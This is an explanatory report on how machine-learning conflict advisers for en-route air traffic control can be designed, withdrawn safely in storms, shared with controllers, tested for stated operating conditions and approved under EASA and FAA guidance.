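*Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert already in use at Maastricht, Eurocontrol's centre for high-altitude traffic over the Low Countries and north-western Germany. The alert normally projects each aircraft along its cleared route for six minutes, but it projects a straight line if the aircraft has left that route or is flying an assigned heading. The straight line is a reasonable fallback, but it can be badly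 wrong in a storm. If an aircraft at 450 knots turns 40 degrees back towards its route after three minutes, it will be about 15 miles from its projected position at the end of the six minutes.

Adapting alerts to conditions makes the absence of an alert harder to interpret. A pair of aircraft that would have set off an alert at 13:00 may not do so at 14:15, and the controller can't tell whether the traffic or the prediction method has changed. The display should therefore mark each aircraft for which the system is predicting a straight path.

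### Fewer suggestions, early enough to use

Suppose the tool finds six conflicts within two minutes. If a controller needs 20 seconds to check each suggestion, checking all six would take the whole two minutes and leave no time for the radio. Showing only the two most urgent suggestions would leave 80 seconds. The display should still show the other four conflicts, but without suggestions. The tool would also have to recalculate each delayed suggestion before showing it, since the earlier manoeuvres would have changed the traffic.

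The evidence for such a limit is indirect. In the flow-management experiment described earlier, one suggestion worked better than three when the tool was reliable. Woroch and colleagues also found that high workload reduced participants' confidence in their choices from 7.0 to 6.5 out of 10 and slowed their responses to other tasks. They did not test a limit that became stricter as workload rose. *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, by Pham, Ali and colleagues, proposes that software adapt to traffic density and the controller's experience, but only as a design principle, without trial results.

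The main risk is that a tool that always ranks the nearest conflict first may delay suggesting a small, early turn until only a large one will work. Ranking conflicts by the time left to act is better than ranking them by the time left before the conflict, because a speed change needs more warning than a climb.

### Reliability for the traffic on the display

Suppose the tool was right in 98% of 10,000 routine test cases and in 32 of 40 cases with aircraft avoiding storms. Its overall reliability is 97.9%, but that figure is almost useless to a controller who expects storms in the next half hour. The storm figure of 80% is more relevant but much less certain, because with only 40 cases the true value could be anywhere from about 65% to 90%.

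Narrower categories describe the present situation better but contain fewer cases. A category for climbing aircraft avoiding storms in dense traffic might contain only three. The display therefore needs a "too few cases to judge" label, so that the controller doesn't mistake a lack of evidence for good performance.

Verbal labels may work better than percentages. Woroch and colleagues chose verbal descriptions for their experiment because some people misuse exact percentages. They cite a 1988 study by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, in which people made better use of alerts that distinguished a possible signal from a likely or urgent one. A label such as "weak: aircraft off route" also shows the controller what to check.

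In the storm, the label should appear only on advice that involves an aircraft off its route. Labeling all advice as weak would be easier to program, but it would discredit advice that is still sound.

### Recognising unfamiliar traffic

Reliability labels work only for situations that someone has thought to test. To catch the rest, software can measure how far the current traffic is from the training data. For unrelated features, a simple distance is:

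*D* = √( ((*x*₁ − μ₁)/*s*₁)² + ((*x*₂ − μ₂)/*s*₂)² + … )

Here *x* is a feature's current value, and μ and *s* are its mean and standard deviation in the training data. Suppose the training data average 12 aircraft, with a standard deviation of 4, and 10% of aircraft off their routes, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. At 14:05, four of the 16 aircraft have turned off their routes. The aircraft count is one standard deviation above its mean, which would not seem unusual on its own, but the off-route share of 25% is three standard deviations above its mean. Together they give a *D* of 3.2.

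Setting the limit on *D* involves the same compromise as setting an alert threshold. If both features follow normal distributions, a limit of 2.4 would flag about 5% of ordinary traffic, or three false warnings an hour with one check a minute. A limit of 3 would cut this to about two every three hours and still catch the storm at 14:05.

*Identifying Out-of-Distribution Samples in Real-Time for Safety-Critical 2D Object Detection* (2022) deals with the same problem in drones that use a neural network to spot other aircraft on camera. In its example, the network should report low confidence about an oddly shaped hot-air balloon but still identify it as something to avoid. Likewise, a conflict tool with low confidence in its solution should still show the conflict.

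Some methods run the network many times and compare the answers, which takes too much computing for a small drone. The paper's own training method recognised unfamiliar objects significantly better than the baseline without slowing the system down. That result is for images, and a control centre has far more computing power than a drone, so the result supports the principle of detecting unfamiliar inputs more than any particular method for air traffic.

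A check for unfamiliar traffic can flag situations the tool handles correctly and miss some that it gets wrong. A false satellite position, for instance, can look ordinary, so the check can't replace a comparison with radar.

### Withdrawing before the peak

The tool should stop giving advice when it can no longer give good advice, but the traffic it handles worst is often the traffic that keeps the controller busiest. Suppose that working without suggestions would take 70% of the controller's time at 14:00, 85% at 14:10, 100% at 14:20 and 115% at 14:30. If the tool stops advising only at 14:25, the controller immediately has more work than time, and may also understand the traffic poorly after relying on advice.

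Withdrawal has to begin earlier:

latest start = time when unaided workload reaches a chosen limit − time to rebuild the picture − safety margin

With a limit of 85%, two minutes to rebuild the picture and a three-minute margin, the latest start is 14:05. De Rooij and colleagues report that a change of shift at Maastricht takes no more than one or two minutes, but the outgoing controller gives a briefing. Two minutes may be too short without a briefing.

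Starting early makes the handover easier but doesn't reduce the workload that follows. The controller would still run out of time at 14:20, so the supervisor has to receive the same warning and act on it:

| Time | Display | Controller | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00, storm forecast | Shades the area expected to close | Asks crews which way they want to go around | Asks flow managers to reduce incoming traffic and calls in a second controller |
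| 14:05, four aircraft off route | Labels advice on those aircraft as weak and gives five minutes' notice that suggestions will stop | Enters the new headings and separates aircraft by level where possible | Confirms the reduction and briefs the second controller |
| 14:10, suggestions stop | Keeps the alerts and marks straight-line forecasts | Resolves all conflicts unaided | Has the second controller follow the traffic |
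| 14:15, sector splits | Shows each controller who has which aircraft | Transfers part of the traffic | Opens the second position |
| 14:30, western half closes | Shows alerts only | Works with wide margins and asks for help early | Keeps traffic below what two people can handle unaided |
| 15:15, traffic normal for 15 minutes | Offers to resume suggestions | Turns them on when ready | Lets traffic increase last |

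The 15-minute wait keeps the tool from switching on and off as each cloud passes. But all this caution also deprives the controller of advice that might still have been right, and it delays flights for a storm that may turn away.

The tool in this example withdraws in stages. This fits de Rooij's argument in *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (2025) that a failure should not remove all support at once. Pham, Ali and colleagues add that a backup should use a different algorithm or data source from the main tool. In the storm, a backup trained on the same quiet afternoons would probably fail too.

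The display also has to show what has gone wrong. In one of de Rooij's experiments, an aircraft under software control did not climb as instructed, and a yellow warning appeared on its label. Most of the controllers seemed surprised and could not immediately tell whether the software, the pilot or the simulator was at fault.

### Sharing flights between controller and software

Software could take full control of the easy flights and leave the rest to the controller, instead of advising on every flight. Maastricht is developing ARGOS partly for this purpose. De Rooij tested the idea in simulations at Delft with Maastricht's controllers. The software controlling the flights followed fixed rules and used no machine learning, and none of the simulations included wind or storms.

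In the first experiment, six controllers each worked 104 flights over about an hour and a half, with 15 to 30 in the airspace at a time. The software suggested which flights it should take, using a different rule for each controller. The controllers could ignore the suggestions, and most did. They assigned flights to the software for 77% of total flight time but issued 51% of the clearances themselves, often taking a flight back for less than a minute to give it a shortcut that the software couldn't offer.

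Two of the six controllers worked with suggestions that split the airspace, with software handling one sector and the controller the other. When de Rooij asked all six about this scheme, three rejected it outright, two saw some use for it, and one did not comment. The thesis's summary describes the three as a majority, though they were half the group. Those who objected wanted the division of work to depend on the traffic situation, not on geography. A sector boundary is a poor guide to difficulty, and aircraft on opposite sides of it can still conflict.

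The controllers' choices support scoring each flight separately. Controllers were more willing to delegate flights that entered and left at the same level. They often delegated a climbing flight once its climb was nearly complete, so a flight's score would have to change along its route.

De Rooij then asked 15 controllers to rate the complexity of one flight added to a real traffic picture, and to mark which other aircraft contributed to it. Within a sector group, all five controllers agreed on whether an aircraft contributed for 84% to 88% of the other aircraft. Much of that agreement would be expected by chance, because they marked only 10% of aircraft overall. If each had marked 10% at random, all five would have agreed on about 59%.

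The study then used machine learning to analyse the ratings. One model found 89% of the aircraft that all five controllers had marked, relying mostly on how close two aircraft would come to each other and whether their levels overlapped. But a second model explained only 16% of the variation in the complexity ratings. Scoring flights is therefore promising for picking out the easiest and hardest, but not yet precise enough to sort those in between. De Rooij recommends leaving doubtful flights with the controller, because giving the controller an easy flight does less harm than giving the software a hard one.

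### Conflicts between flights under different control

A mixed conflict is between one aircraft handled by the controller and one handled by the software. If 16 aircraft are split equally between the two, 64 of the 120 possible pairs are mixed. In the first experiment, flights delegated to the software were shown in blue. One controller missed a mixed conflict until the short-term alert went off, because the software's aircraft had emerged from "a sea of blue aircraft". All six controllers said they paid less attention to delegated flights, although they were still responsible for them.

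De Rooij's last experiment tested a way to prevent mixed conflicts. Fourteen controllers worked the same 25 minutes of traffic twice, with software handling about half the flights. One scheme gave the software simple overflights and Amsterdam traffic. The other predicted which flights would come close to each other and assigned both to either the controller or the software.

Nine controllers preferred the second scheme, two preferred the first and three had no preference. Controllers checked significantly fewer mixed pairs under the second scheme. The short-term alert went off for eight controllers, always under the first scheme. This is not decisive evidence against the first scheme, because the main cause was a single encounter in which the software descended an Amsterdam arrival later than local agreements require. Total distance flown did not differ significantly. Workload was significantly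 lower under the second scheme only in the last five minutes, when the first scheme left controllers with a larger share of the flights.

The controller had to resolve every mixed conflict, even when the software could easily have done so by starting a planned descent earlier. De Rooij and colleagues describe two alternatives, in which the software proposes a solution or moves its own aircraft. But if the controller and the software act at the same time, they can recreate the conflict. With two aircraft at 36,000 feet, for example, each might descend one to 35,000. The display therefore has to show who is responsible for resolving each conflict.

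Storms would test this scheme harder than any of the experiments did. By 14:15, most of the aircraft in the open half of the invented sector would be close to several others, so a rule that keeps interacting flights together would put nearly all of them in one group. If the software can't handle that group, the controller would go from handling eight flights to nearly 16. De Rooij suggests reassigning flights when weather changes their complexity, but has not tested this.

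### What MAHALO and ARTIMATION recommend

The MAHALO and ARTIMATION projects turned their trials of advisory tools into design guidelines. Cocchioni and colleagues based MAHALO's 20 on trial results, controllers' comments and workshops, and a joint list from the two projects has the same mixed origins. Of the two, only MAHALO used machine learning. The evidence behind the main guidelines varies:

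| Guideline | Basis |
|---|---|
| Adapt advice to each controller's preferred separation distance | Trial data, though from small subgroups |
| Do not expect more explanation to increase acceptance | Trial data |
| Do not expect advice based on group habits to help acceptance | Trial data, but one Swedish scenario suggests otherwise |
| Collect far more data before modelling an individual | Experience of building the tool |
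| Give advice before the controller has decided what to do | Judgement, since neither project tested different timings |
| Keep detailed explanations for tasks without time pressure | Mainly the opinions of controllers and students |
| Let controllers change or reject advice | Controllers' comments |
| Explain advice that differs from what the controller would do | Reasoning supported by comments |

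The guidelines on time pressure matter most in a storm. Cocchioni and colleagues argue that a controller with little time generally wants any workable solution, and that the display then needs to show only the separation that solution would produce. The ARTIMATION experts likewise preferred the simplest display. However, neither trial included wrong advice or abnormal conditions, and the simplest display may make errors harder to catch. A sensible compromise is to show the separation by default and warn the controller if either aircraft is off its route.

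Personalised advice is also harder to justify in the storm, because a model of one controller's habits has even fewer storm examples to learn from than a model of the whole group. The standard techniques taught in controller training would be a better fallback. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend checking personalised advice against performance targets regardless of conditions, because copying one person can make the whole system perform worse.

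### Training on when the tool is weak

A warning label is useful to controllers only if they know how to respond to it. In *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, Masalonis (2003) gave controllers a simulated conflict tool that was very reliable in normal traffic but less reliable when some aircraft left their flight plans. One group learned about this weakness beforehand.

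The trained group trusted the tool less in traffic where it was weak, as intended, but their overall performance was no better. They reported more real conflicts but also more false ones, which suggests they had become readier to report conflicts rather than better at recognising them. For example, someone whose hit rate rises from 80% to 88% while their false alarm rate rises from 10% to 17% is almost no better at telling real conflicts from false ones.

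In the flow-management experiment, by contrast, training did help busy participants. Woroch and colleagues gave them a simple rule using only three extra slides and a reference card. Training for the storm should be just as specific. The instruction "if either aircraft is off its route, measure the distance yourself" is more useful than "be careful in bad weather".

Controllers need simulator sessions in which the tool withdraws on time, withdraws late or gives plausible but wrong advice, as well as sessions in which it works well. De Rooij's first six controllers distrusted the software after a ten-minute introduction but had largely come to trust it by the end of the session. Because that software almost never made a mistake, the session didn't teach them when to distrust it.

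Controllers also need practice without the tool. Turning it off during quiet hours is easy and keeps basic skills in use, but it doesn't prepare them to take over in heavy traffic. If 200 controllers each spent four half-days a year practising such takeovers in a simulator, the total would be 400 working days, or about two full-time posts.

### Staffing that leaves capacity for takeover

In 1997, the National Academies warned planners not to change air traffic control in ways that would destroy its ability to recover from failures. That ability depends partly on spare human capacity, which an employer may be tempted to remove once advice has reduced the workload. De Rooij notes that ARGOS could let the same number of staff handle larger or busier sectors.

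In the last Delft experiment, one controller had up to 35 aircraft, with software handling about half. Four pairs of controllers had shared this traffic on the day it was recorded. Maastricht's limits for one controller in the same combined airspace are 20 aircraft for sustained periods and 24 at peaks. If the software had withdrawn at the busiest point, the controller would have had 11 aircraft more than the peak limit. If flights take an average of 15 minutes to cross the airspace and no more enter, getting back to 24 would take nearly five minutes. In a storm it could take longer, because detours keep aircraft in the sector and neighbouring controllers may have nowhere else to send theirs.

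De Rooij proposes a cap on the total number of flights and a minimum number under human control. The minimum keeps the controller practised and alert, but it means giving them some flights the software could have handled. The cap should depend on how quickly help can arrive. If a second controller can take over part of the sector within ten minutes, the supervisor can accept more traffic than if the nearest available controller is at home.

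In the invented sector, holding back four flights for 20 minutes each would cause 80 minutes of delay, sometimes on afternoons when the storm misses. A standby controller would reduce that delay but would have little to do on most days. An employer has to choose between more delay and an often idle controller before the storm, because by 14:20 the controller on duty has no time left to make up for a shortage of staff.

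## Testing and approving advice for stated conditions

A supervisor can stop a tool's advice in time only if somebody has already worked out which traffic the tool can handle. Developers record this in an operational design domain, the written set of conditions in which a system should work. For example, a claim that the tool is right 99.9% of the time would apply only with up to 18 aircraft, accurate positions and no storms. The developer then needs test results up to those limits.

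Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) describe an operational domain as the parameters and values that define the environment in which an aviation system must work properly. EASA uses that term for the whole system and "operational design domain" for the part that contains the learned model. The two can differ, for example if a sector includes aircraft without transponders and conventional software removes them from the model's input. The system still operates among those aircraft, so the display has to warn the controller that the model's advice does not account for them.

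### A sample entry for a conflict adviser

The limits in this example are invented:

| Condition | Limit | How the software checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Airspace | One named high-altitude sector, with its present routes | Version of the route database |
| Density | Up to 18 aircraft, now and in the 20-minute forecast | Aircraft count, every minute |
| Complexity | Up to six aircraft climbing or descending, and no aircraft in more than two conflicts | Cleared levels and the conflict probe |
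| Weather | No more than one aircraft off its cleared route, and no storm forecast within 30 miles of the conflict | Tracks, clearances and the weather feed |
| Data quality | Radar and broadcast positions within 1 mile of each other | Comparison at every radar update |
| Equipment | Two working radars that do not depend on satellite time, and a working short-term alert | Status messages |
| Excluded events | Emergencies, radio failures and newly closed airspace | The controller presses a key |

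Each limit must be something the software can measure during operations. "Moderate traffic" would be useless as a limit because nobody could tell when the traffic had stopped being moderate. The last row is the weakest because it depends on a controller remembering to press a key during an emergency. The data limit would catch the 7.5-mile position error in the Delft experiment, but not a false position that had drifted by half a mile.

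These limits also allow the worst values to occur together, with 18 aircraft, six of them climbing and one off its route. If the developer has not tested that combination, the entry should exclude it, perhaps by lowering the density limit to 14 whenever an aircraft leaves its route.

### Why 36 combinations need 108,000 cases

Let a case be one conflict for which the tool gives one piece of advice, and a failure be advice that would lead to a loss of separation or a secondary conflict. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

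(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Showing with 95% confidence that a tool fails less than once in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. That number is 1,000 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3.

A developer might divide the traffic into three densities, three levels of complexity and four operating conditions (routine, storm avoidance, faulty position data and an emergency). Testing 3,000 cases in each of the 36 combinations would take 108,000 cases. If the developer spread 3,000 cases evenly over all 36, each combination would get about 83. Even if the advice never failed in those 83 cases, the true failure rate for that combination could be as high as 3.5%.

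If the developer claims reliability only in routine conditions, nine combinations and 27,000 cases are enough to test that narrower claim. Testers should still try the other 27 combinations to see whether the tool stops giving advice when it should.

Requiring a perfect score, however, can reject good tools. A tool that fails once in 10,000 cases is ten times better than the claim, but it has only a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a failure, and about a 1 in 50,000 chance of doing so in all 36 combinations. A sensible plan would allow a few failures and test more cases. Supporting the same claim takes about 4,700 cases if one failure is allowed and 6,300 if two are. The developer has to fix the number of cases beforehand, because someone who keeps testing until the figures look good could eventually pass a bad tool.

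The 95% confidence also applies to only one combination at a time. A tool with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 in every combination would pass the 3,000-case test in about two of the 36 by luck. To be 95% confident about all 36 together, testers would need about 6,600 cases without a failure in each, or 237,000 in total.

One failure in 1,000 is a fairly lenient target, since in a sector with 40 conflicts a day it allows a faulty suggestion about every 25 days. Testing to a target of one in 100,000 would require 10.8 million cases.

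### Checking the advice with conventional software

Developers can reduce this burden by having conventional software check each suggestion before the controller sees it. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* lists a similar arrangement, called runtime assurance, as a research topic. Even if the conventional software can guarantee safe performance, there is still reason to use machine learning to generate conflict advice, because checking that a proposed turn avoids every neighbouring aircraft is easier than finding a good turn.

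Suppose tests show that the learned model fails in fewer than 10% of cases and that the checker catches at least 99% of its faulty suggestions. A faulty suggestion would then reach the controller in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. By the same formula, the first claim needs about 30 cases without a failure and the second needs about 300 faulty suggestions, all caught, so each combination needs about 330 cases instead of 3,000. Engineers would have to write or collect faulty suggestions that resemble the model's real mistakes. The calculation also fails if one false position misleads both the model and the checker.

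### Cases that are not independent

The formula assumes that each case is a fresh trial. Conflicts from the same afternoon share the same wind, routes and faulty radar, so they contain less information than their number suggests. A standard correction is:

effective number of cases = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of cases from each day and ρ is the correlation between results on the same day. With 3,000 storm cases from ten days and a modest correlation of 0.05, the effective number of cases is only 188, so the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1.6%. Collecting 30 conflicts from each of 100 stormy days would be much better than collecting 300 from each of ten.

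A test is also no longer independent once developers have used it to improve the tool. Hawk's second set of instructor grades may have this problem. Developers need to reserve unseen cases for the final test and use new ones after each failed attempt.

### Simulation and deliberately rare events

Simulation is the only practical way to get enough cases for all 36 combinations. At one case a second, 108,000 cases take 30 hours, and developers can repeat the whole test after each update. But if the simulator's pilots always respond within ten seconds, none of those cases will show what happens when a pilot takes 40 seconds. Every case shares that error, and the formula does not account for it. Engineers need to compare the simulator with real tracks in each condition, because a simulator that matches routine climbs well may not reproduce detours around storms.

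Testers can also include rare events far more often than they occur in real traffic. Keane and colleagues report that the British digital twin can generate training scenarios from prompts to a large language model. The same method could produce unusual test cases, but someone would have to check that a scenario labelled "radio failure in heavy traffic" contains both conditions and does not duplicate one in the training set.

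A test with many rare events gives a misleading overall failure rate unless the developer weights the results by how often each condition occurs:

overall failure rate = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …

Here *w* is a condition's share of real traffic and *f* is the failure rate in that condition. Suppose a tool fails in 0.05% of routine cases and 4% of storm cases. If storms make up 2% of cases, the overall failure rate is 0.13%, and storms cause more than 60% of the failures. Buyers need the separate rates, not just the average, to do this calculation for their own airspace.

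Some tests search for the situations that a tool handles worst. They are excellent for finding faults, but the tool's failure rate in them does not estimate its failure rate in service.

### Silent trials beside live operations

In a silent trial, the tool runs on live data and records its advice, but controllers never see that advice. This tests the tool on real winds, late clearances and duplicate tracks without putting anyone at risk. The trial should also measure how often traffic leaves the operational design domain, because a tool that has to switch off for two hours of every busy afternoon may not be worth buying.

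In a silent trial, the controller resolves the conflict without seeing the advice, so engineers have to simulate what the advice would have done, starting from the real traffic at that moment. The trial therefore tests the system's inputs more thoroughly than the consequences of its advice. It also does not show whether controllers would notice bad advice, so trials in which they see the advice have to follow.

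Silent trials take a very long time to collect rare combinations of conditions. If 1% of a sector's 40 daily conflicts involve heavy, complex traffic avoiding storms, a trial there will record an average of 0.4 such cases a day and take more than 20 years to reach 3,000. Fifty similar sectors could collect that many in five months, but neighbouring sectors share storms, and good results in one sector do not necessarily apply to another. Silent trials are therefore better suited to checking the simulator than to replacing it.

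### Monitoring after approval

Once controllers use the tool, its owner has to keep checking whether the original test results still hold. In the sector with 40 conflicts a day, a tool that fails once in 1,000 cases will average 1.2 failures in 30 days. If the failure rate quadruples, perhaps after a route change, the average becomes 4.8. An alarm set at four failures would catch that change within the first 30 days about 71% of the time, and would go off falsely in about 3% of 30-day periods with no change. For a combination of conditions that makes up 1% of cases, collecting enough cases for the same check would take about eight years.

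Forecast errors can give a much earlier warning. Every flight produces one within minutes, so a rise in the average error for climbs could show within days. The owner should also track how often traffic approaches or crosses each limit of the domain. A high acceptance rate is poor evidence that the advice is reliable, since controllers can accept faulty advice.

When controllers follow the model's advice, they change the traffic. If developers retrain the model on records of that traffic, it may partly learn from its own earlier suggestions. Developers should mark the flights that the advice influenced and keep some data from periods when the model was off.

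### Which texts are binding

The main texts come from EASA, the FAA and two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States. The joint standard from EUROCAE and SAE is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

| Text | Legal force | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2023/1768 on air traffic equipment | Binding law, not specific to AI | In force |
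| EU AI Act | Binding law, but its high-risk requirements reach air traffic equipment only through aviation rules | In force since August 2024, with obligations phased in |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | None yet | Published in November 2025, consultation closed |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | None | Published in March 2024 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | None | Published in June 2026, comments closed on 12 August |
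| FAA AI safety roadmap, Version I | None, since it is a plan | Published in July 2024 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Voluntary unless a regulator accepts it as a way to comply | Draft |

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy, apply only indirectly to air traffic management equipment. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that the European Commission must take them into account when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07, a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, in response to those requirements. Such specifications are technical standards that would normally bind a developer only once they form part of the basis for approving a particular product.

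AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes the proposal as the first of two stages. The second would apply the general requirements to each branch of aviation, including air traffic management. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on the drone-rules website 120magl, expected the second stage in 2026, but EASA's account of its work in September 2026 does not mention a second proposal. EASA's plan for this rulemaking lists air traffic service providers, controllers and their training organisations among those affected.

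Until then, a conflict adviser in Europe falls under the general equipment rules. EASA's *NPA 2025-06* (2025) explains that these cover how equipment is certified or declared and how the organisations that design or make it are approved. Equipment that helps to separate aircraft needs certification, so an adviser probably would too. In 2025, EASA proposed changes to the supporting guidance and specifications, but presented them as regular updates, not as rules for machine learning.

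The joint standard, ED-324, is late. In August 2025, SAE International (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The draft went out for comment in August 2025 as a "process standard", which would tell developers how to organise and document their work. Regulators would still decide whether to accept the result.

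### Which tools the guidance covers

EASA classifies advisory software as Level 1, or assistance to a human, if it leaves every decision and action to the controller. The software would be Level 2 if it could issue clearances itself and the controller could override it.

Issue 02 deals mainly with supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. One of its worked examples is a learned forecast of climbs and descents. It does not cover reinforcement learning, which EASA (2026) added in Proposed Issue 03. Most of the simulation studies described earlier used reinforcement learning, so the guidance that applies to their programs is still a draft.

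Approval also depends on the software's assurance level, which ranges from 1 (most critical) to 4 for air traffic software. EASA says in Issue 02 that it will at first refuse learned components at levels 1 and 2. A developer might argue that an adviser belongs at level 3 or 4 because the controller can reject bad advice, but this argument weakens as traffic gets denser and advice takes longer to check. The safety assessment should use measurements of how well controllers catch errors in the busiest permitted traffic.

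The FAA's roadmap is mainly about aircraft and excludes AI that improves the efficient use of airspace. This appears to exclude SMART, the agency's planning tool. DOT's *U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) may fill part of the gap, because it sets directives for AI use within the department, which includes the FAA. The roadmap is still a useful guide to how the FAA approaches learned software. It estimated in 2024 that regulators might agree on methods for highly critical learned systems in three to five years.

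### Operating conditions, people and monitoring

EASA's Issue 02 calls for a defined operational domain, representative data and confidence that a model will be robust in all foreseeable conditions. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking developers whether their evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions". The FAA expects developers of learned software to consider the full range of conditions the software will meet during its life.

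EASA wants explanations to give the right detail at the right time, and points out that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. Its conference paper also suggests asking whether the human role is realistic in abnormal operations. That is a better test than whether the controller has a reject button. The European pilots' association goes further and, in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, calls "black box" systems unsuitable when nobody can understand or trace their decisions. In the controller trials, however, more explanation did little to improve acceptance and sometimes took extra time, so developers should test whether an explanation helps controllers catch faulty advice. The FAA would treat most of these human-factors problems as ordinary automation issues, which makes the older experiments on conventional tools directly relevant.

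Issue 02 provides for recording data to monitor safety and support accident investigations. EASA's conference paper adds questions about declining performance and changes in the data. The FAA separates "learned" software, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" software, which continues to change. Each update to learned software needs its own safety assurance, so a developer who updates a model every month may have to repeat much of the testing each time. The FAA considers learning software a research topic for now.

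### Full coverage with one case per combination

None of these provisions sets a minimum number of cases for each density, level of complexity or abnormal condition. EASA comes closest because it expects test data to cover the whole operational design domain, but developers have to propose the categories. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA offers little guidance on defining the domain and tracing it through to the model, which leaves much of this work to developers.

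Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose dividing each parameter into ranges and removing combinations of ranges that are physically impossible or not critical to safety. They then list every remaining combination that the tests have missed, so that developers can add test cases until all of them are covered.

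The example is a cockpit collision-avoidance system, not a tool for controllers. It initially uses 100 bins for relative height, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed and 60 for the time to closest approach. These four parameters alone give 6.1 million combinations, more than three times the 1.97 million records in the test database. The method cuts the space to be checked by roughly 60%.

For a conflict adviser, some combinations could be removed in the same way because they are physically impossible. For example, two aircraft 60 miles apart cannot lose separation within two minutes at a closing speed of 900 knots. Removing a combination only because it is rare is riskier, and Stefani and colleagues say that the authority would have to agree to it. The method also does not handle categories that have no natural order, so many abnormal conditions, such as a radio failure or a closed block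 of airspace, would need separate treatment.

Even complete coverage shows little about reliability, because one test case is enough to cover a combination. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that coverage does not guarantee correct behaviour. In the earlier example, 36 cases, one in each combination, would give full coverage, but showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in every combination would take 108,000 cases. A developer could also reach full coverage with fewer cases by using wider bins, such as one bin for 10 to 20 aircraft.

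Authorities can ask for better evidence without waiting for the new rules. For each combination of conditions, they could request the number of independent cases, the number of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate and the source of the cases. If a developer has only 12 cases of heavy traffic avoiding storms, the upper bound is about 22% even with no failures. The approval should then exclude that combination.
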